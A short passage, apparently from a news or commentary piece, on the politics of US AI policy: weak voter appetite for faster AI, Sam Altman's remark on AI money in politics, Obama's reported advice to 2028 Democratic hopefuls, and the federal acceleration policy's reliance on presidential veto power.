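Even so, there is little evidence that voters have rewarded anyone for wanting faster AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Tuddenham reports that Obama has urged Democrats who hope to run for president in 2028 to make AI a central issue, and those who take his advice will have seen the same polls. For now, the federal policy of speeding up AI depends on a president who can veto bills until January 2029 and on officials he can replace at any time.
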